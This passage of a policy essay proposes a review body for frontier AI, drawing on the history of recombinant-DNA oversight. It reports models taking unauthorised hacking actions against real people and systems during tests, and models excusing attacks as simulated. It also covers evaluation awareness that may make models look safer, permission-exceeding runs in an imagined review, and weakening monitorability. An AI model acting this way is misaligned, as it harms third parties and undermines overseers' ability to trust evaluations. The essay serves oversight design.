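A review body should pay particular attention to how AI companies use their own models internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review process that precedes a model's internal deployment. Anthropic also judges that catastrophic harm from a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, is more likely to come from use within the company than from outside use. A review body could therefore ask for notice of large training runs and require approval before general internal use and again before release.

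Testing has to come before approval, but testing can itself do harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a hacking challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In ten of the 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. A committee that only reads test results would have missed this danger, so a review body would also need rules for the tests themselves, much as the 1976 Guidelines had rules for handling material whose risks nobody knew.

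### Graded precautions

The RAC set containment levels by estimating an experiment's danger from its ingredients, such as the species that supplied the DNA. These estimates were rough guesses even in biology. An AI model's main ingredients are training data and computing power, and neither reliably indicates what the finished model can do.

Sydney Brenner's later scheme for GMAG is a better starting point because it followed the steps that lead to harm. For a cyberattack, *access* would be the chance that a malicious user gets past the model's safeguards, *expression* the chance that the model then gives help that works, and *damage* the chance that the resulting attack hurts someone. A company serving a few vetted customers would then need fewer precautions than one that published the weights of an equally capable model. Users can remove the safeguards from published weights, so the chance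 of access is close to one.

Brenner's multiplication needs a correction, however, because attackers, unlike bacteria, plan, try again and tell one another what worked. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the safeguards and people make 100,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, or more than 99.99 percent. For widely available models, the committee should therefore base its precautions mainly on how much harm a successful attacker could do, and give much less credit for safeguards that usually work.

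Grading by ability also puts a great deal of weight on tests. If the tests miss an ability, the model gets the wrong precautions.

### Models that suspect a test

AI models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, as AISI found with an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and this could lead them to appear safer than they are. No biosafety committee had to deal with anything similar. In the polyoma experiment, for example, the mice could not change the results in response to NIH oversight.

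A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to find out whether it does. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. The judge connected those signs to a concrete choice the model had made in 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the suspicion altered the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

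Some invented figures show why a committee would want that estimate. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is unsafe. Suppose also that a safe model always passes its test, and an unsafe model that does not detect the test passes 20 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 2 percent. But if an unsafe model usually detects the test, and so passes 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only from 10 percent to about 9 percent.

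Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they recreated the July incident in simulations. Claude Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people.

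Good results are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More tests of the same kind would probably not settle the question.

A review body would therefore also need evidence from ordinary use. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. The body could approve a system for a limited period and require monitoring records before renewing the approval. Those records would be less useful if monitoring also gets worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties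 that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Committees inside the companies

Local biosafety committees made sense because thousands of laboratories were doing broadly similar work, and nearby colleagues knew the people and the facilities. A university also had fairly little at stake in any one experiment. An AI company's staff know their systems well, but the company may depend on a single model for much of its income, so an internal committee would find it much harder to refuse approval.

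Scientists noticed the conflict of interest even at Asilomar. Roy Curtiss recalled in an NPR report by Greenfieldboyce (2025) that the researchers there were "essentially evaluating their own work and its impact on society". Members of a company committee would do the same, often while holding shares in the company.

An internal committee could still handle small changes, such as a routine update, and pass larger ones to the national body. The national body should choose the committee's outside members and audit a random sample of the changes the committee did not refer. The American gain-of-function policy allows audits of up to a quarter of researchers' declarations. If the national body audited at that rate, a company that wrongly classed ten changes as minor would have about a 6 percent chance (0.75^10) of escaping every audit, assuming an audit always finds the error.

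The local layer would still be needed with so few developers, because companies adjust models after release in addition to submitting a few finished ones each year. A national committee that had to approve every adjustment would soon face the heavy workload that the NIH wanted to avoid in 1976.

### Lay members

Lay members were most useful when a committee had to decide how much risk was acceptable, and for whom. They needed time to learn and access to people who could explain the work. The citizens' board in Cambridge had both. Harvard and MIT scientists explained their plans to the board, which also held public debates between people who wanted different safety rules.

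Aidinoff and Kaiser add in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (Issues in Science and Technology) that groups in Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other cities worked out their own rules rather than simply adopting the federal ones. They conclude from this and other cases that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn public trust. Their argument applies at least as strongly to AI, where company secrecy adds to the technical difficulty.

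In The Conversation, Maynard and Dudley credit nanotechnology's success partly to early consultation with activists, scholars and other non-experts, and worry that AI policy has relied too heavily on company heads and technical specialists. The consultation may well have reduced public hostility. But the nanotechnology committees had little visible effect on laboratory safety, so an AI body would need lay members who can vote as well as comment.

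Lay members could vote on general rules, such as which benefits justify which risks, and sit on the panels that examine individual models. They would need pay, technical advisers who do not work for the companies, and access to confidential material. GMAG's dispute over secrecy is a reason to settle confidentiality terms before appointing anyone. GMAG also had good reason to include laboratory workers, and employees of AI companies may likewise be the first to see problems.

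Lay members may defer to the specialists or slow the committee down. Cambridge, for example, took about eight months to go from the mayor's first hearing to an ordinance. A committee can avoid most of this delay by settling the general rules before it has a particular model to review, as the RAC did with its questions for gene therapy trials.

### Open meetings and trade secrets

The RAC's open meetings suited academic biologists, who intended to publish anyway. Companies were more reluctant to discuss their work openly, and both the RAC and GMAG protected them by keeping some discussions private. In frontier AI, most of the important information belongs to companies, and some of it could help an attacker.

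METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up research at the company. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. That disclosure is much better than silence, but much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers cannot check whether METR chose the right one.

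A dispute over bird flu shows the trouble with leaving such questions until the work is finished. By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a standing committee that advises the US government, recommended publishing the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. But nobody had a working system for sharing those details only with the scientists who needed them.

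In March 2012 the board considered revised papers and new information, and changed its advice. It supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared by the end of June. The board may have been right both times, since the papers had changed. But it first considered the work after the experiments were over, so it could influence only their publication.

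Withholding information can also reveal that it is important. Physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission shortly before the United States entered the Second World War. Soviet physicists noticed the gap in the journals and took it as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility, as Aidinoff and Kaiser recount in Issues in Science and Technology. An AI company's rivals could similarly infer where to look from a sudden redaction on one subject.

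A frontier AI committee could hold its technical discussions in private, then publish the question it considered, the votes, its reasons and a description of what it left out. Before testing starts, it should agree with the company on the categories of redaction, and an official should have the final say on them. The decisive argument would still take place in private, which is a real loss. Publishing the full record after about two years would recover some of it, because commercial secrets in AI lose their value quickly. That record should still omit instructions for making a weapon, which don't lose their value as quickly.

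### Pooled incident reports

Pooling reports works only if people submit them and someone reads them together. Many gene therapy researchers failed to submit theirs. AI companies have an advantage because they can search records of what their models did, though they have to search the right records.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which Anthropic found in August after coming across more transcripts while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million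 of them, and found no other case as serious.

All four incidents occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built. If several companies use one supplier, each may see a single odd event and treat it as bad luck. A national body that received every report could spot the connection and warn the supplier's other customers.

Companies should have to report serious incidents within days, in a common format. Individuals should also be able to report in confidence, because colleagues do not always speak up unprompted. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew about the Chinese scientist who created the first gene-edited babies and did not stop him. The national body could then publish summaries that leave out anything an attacker could use. AISI published an account of its own July incident a week after discovering it, so publication can be quick, although AISI has no shareholders to consider.

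The reporting system could easily penalize the most careful companies. A firm that scans 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than a firm that scans none, and will look worse if the public sees only the totals. Each report should therefore state how much the company searched. The body should also treat honest reports of near misses leniently, as the NIH proposes to do in its draft biosafety policy.

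### Planned narrowing of scope

The RAC could exempt most work with *E. coli* K-12 because the strain stayed much the same while scientists studied it. AI companies replace their models within months, and a new model may have abilities the old one lacked. A good safety record is therefore a decent reason to exempt new models that are no more capable than those already in wide use, but not to exempt frontier AI as a whole.

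It still makes sense to start with a broad scope. Vermeer describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easy to change before people can see its effects and hard to change afterward. Lie detectors, which Aidinoff and Kaiser discuss, are an example. American judges mostly kept them out of trials, but by 1983 employers outside the federal government were giving job applicants more than a million tests a year, despite little scientific evidence that the tests worked.

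The committee could publish the conditions for an exemption in advance. It might require a year of wide use, no serious incident that suggests a continuing danger, and agreement from outside evaluators. An exemption should end if someone finds a way to make an exempt model much more capable, for example by connecting it to new tools. The committee should require stronger evidence before exempting a model with published weights, because it could not recall the copies if it later withdrew the exemption.

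The exemption from review should depend on what a model can do. Basing it on how a model compares with the best ones would be a mistake, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better one exists. As the best models improve, last year's will start to look ordinary, and companies will argue that reviewing them is a waste of time.

### Rules that can change without a new law

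The NIH could revise its Guidelines without asking Congress because they were conditions on its own grants. A frontier AI body would need a statute first, so the closer precedent is Britain, where the 1978 regulations on genetic manipulation were made under an existing safety law. An AI law could set out the review body's powers and the companies' right of appeal, and leave test methods, thresholds and reporting forms to rules that the body can update.

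The history of encryption shows what can happen when rules are not kept up to date. In 1979 the National Security Agency began discussing its concerns openly with American academics, and they reached some agreement on limited review of cryptography research. According to Vermeer, the agreement later broke down, partly because the government stopped consulting outsiders. Banks and online shops came to need strong encryption while export rules still treated it as a munition. Software standards therefore included deliberately weak encryption for export, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security flaws connected with this practice.

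If a review body can easily update its rules, it can also easily weaken them. The NIH, for example, ended the RAC's last reviews in 2019 without a vote in Congress. One safeguard would be to let the body tighten a rule at once but require public comment and written reasons before it loosens one. Companies could reasonably call this lopsided, because unnecessary restrictions also do harm. An emergency restriction could therefore expire after six months unless the body produced evidence for renewing it.

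### How fast a committee would have to work

The RAC discussed gene therapy trials at quarterly meetings, so a submission could wait up to three months. AI changes a good deal in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

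With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks the best model can do grows about 1.8-fold in three months (2^(3/3.6)) and tenfold in a year. If the best model could do 20-hour tasks when a company made its submission, the best model three months later could do tasks of about 36 hours. During the wait, the committee's tests and assumptions would be getting out of date and competitors would be making progress, even if the submitted model did not improve.

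The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. If a doubling time of 3.6 months were off by 10 percent either way, horizons would grow between about 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold in three months. But one possible error would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

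Equal multiples of a time horizon also do not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons do not measure danger either, so a 1.8-fold increase is a good reason to avoid quarterly meetings but does not mean that the risk has grown 1.8-fold.

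### An imagined review

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to release it. A national committee of 12 members has its own staff, and independent evaluators already work inside the company. The timetable might look like this.

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The company submits its test results, safeguards, known incidents and release plans |
| Day 2 | Staff choose a routine or a full review; any three members can insist on a full one |
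| Day 5 | Members send written questions |
| Day 10 | The company answers, and the evaluators start checking the answers against its records |
| Day 17 | The evaluators deliver their report |
| Day 19 | The committee questions the company and the evaluators in private |
| Day 21 | The committee votes and publishes its decision with reasons |

The staff choose a full review because the model is much better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software. One written question is how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. The evaluators compare 200 runs that show signs of suspicion with 200 that don't. The model exceeds its permissions in 2 of the runs with signs of suspicion and 12 of the runs without. The overall rate is 3.5 percent, but the committee gives more weight to the 6 percent rate in the runs without signs of suspicion, because those runs are probably closer to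 ordinary use.

On day 21, the committee lets the company offer the model to customers from its own servers, with monitoring and human approval required for certain actions. It does not let the company publish the weights. The approval lasts 90 days, and the company must submit records from real use to renew it. On METR's measure, the best models would have advanced by about 14 percent during the review, compared with 78 percent over three months.

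The rules must also cover what happens when the committee misses a deadline. The FDA's approach, which lets a drug trial start if the agency does not object in time, would work well for routine updates to AI models. In a full review, the model should probably stay unreleased until the committee decides, because otherwise a company could gain approval by overwhelming the staff with paperwork. The committee should have to explain the delay in public.

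Three weeks may be too short to discover an unexpected dangerous ability. Evaluators could start during training, but some problems will appear only after many people have used the model. A longer review would catch more problems, but it would also give developers outside the country's jurisdiction more time to get ahead. If the members are still unsure on day 21, they could allow a release to a few hundred vetted users and keep collecting evidence.
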